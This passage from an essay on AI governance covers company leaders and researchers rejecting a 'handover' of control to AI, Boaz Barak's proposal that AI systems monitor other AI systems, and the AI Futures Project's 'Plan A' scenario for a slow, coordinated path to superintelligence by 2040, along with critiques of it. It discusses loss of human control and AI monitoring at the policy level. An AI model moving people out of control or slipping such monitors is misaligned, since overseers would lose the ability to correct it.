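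Rivals took the opportunity to present themselves as defenders of humanity. Altman had said earlier in the month that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control" was a terrible sales pitch. Amodei replied that some executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. He had a point, since OpenAI was also trying to build an automated researcher.

Researchers at both companies rejected a handover too. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, disavowed the idea. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wanted AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep dangerous ones in check, which would work only if capabilities did not rise too fast. As thezvi points out, Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce such a limit. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, wanted the government to find out how much companies had already automated their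 research.

Competition may settle the matter before any of them do. roon wrote that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI to succeed. In 1972 McCarthy had suggested that people could wait until intelligent machines existed and then ask them for policy advice. By 2026 the companies were starting to ask AI for such advice, but had not agreed on when people should overrule it.

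### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project thinks the companies have no adequate plan and has written one for governments. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues describe "Plan A", an imagined history in which people reach superintelligence slowly and on purpose. It works roughly as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence.
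2. Companies make all AI research public, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce limits.
3. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which prevents any small group from controlling the only superintelligent machines.
4. Countries enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence for computing hardware.
5. The companies increase capabilities gradually and together, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

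Larsen and colleagues present this as a recommendation and do not expect governments to follow it. They wrote a scenario because a proposal that sounds good may prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe, year by year, how it would succeed. They also wrote supplements on topics such as secret AI projects and verification, and compared Plan A with four alternatives. Their work is far more detailed than what Wiener, Good or the Asilomar participants of 2017 offered, and unlike the companies' frameworks, it covers what happens when a rival continues development.

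Lifland, one of the six, set out the main disagreement with Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter. If the lead is one year and the safety work takes five, slowing down alone provides at most a fifth of the necessary time before China catches up. If the safety work takes only one year, Amodei's approach could be enough, but neither man can prove how long it will take.

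Getting the two governments to agree would be difficult. Trump and the Chinese press had both dismissed Amodei's milder proposal in September. Lifland would have the United States pause its research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, but an American law could not bind Chinese companies.

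McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions is also an objection to publishing all AI research. If the details of what speeds up research become public, every laboratory can use them, including those that ignore the agreement. Plan A's limits are supposed to prevent this, so governments would have to be able to enforce them before companies published everything. But secrecy can also keep readers from checking conclusions, as it did with METR's.

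Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures in general. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that policies built on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, because inequality would then be one of its real dangers. Spreading the technology among dozens of companies partly addresses this concern. But a delay until 2040 would also postpone benefits, and people who needed a new medicine in 2035 would be among those harmed.

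Plan A's schedule is the most out of date. Its scenario begins with an agreement in 2029, but after METR's report, Plan A's own contributors expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. Lifland therefore now wants a pause as soon as possible, which would have to come before most of the institutions Plan A describes exist.
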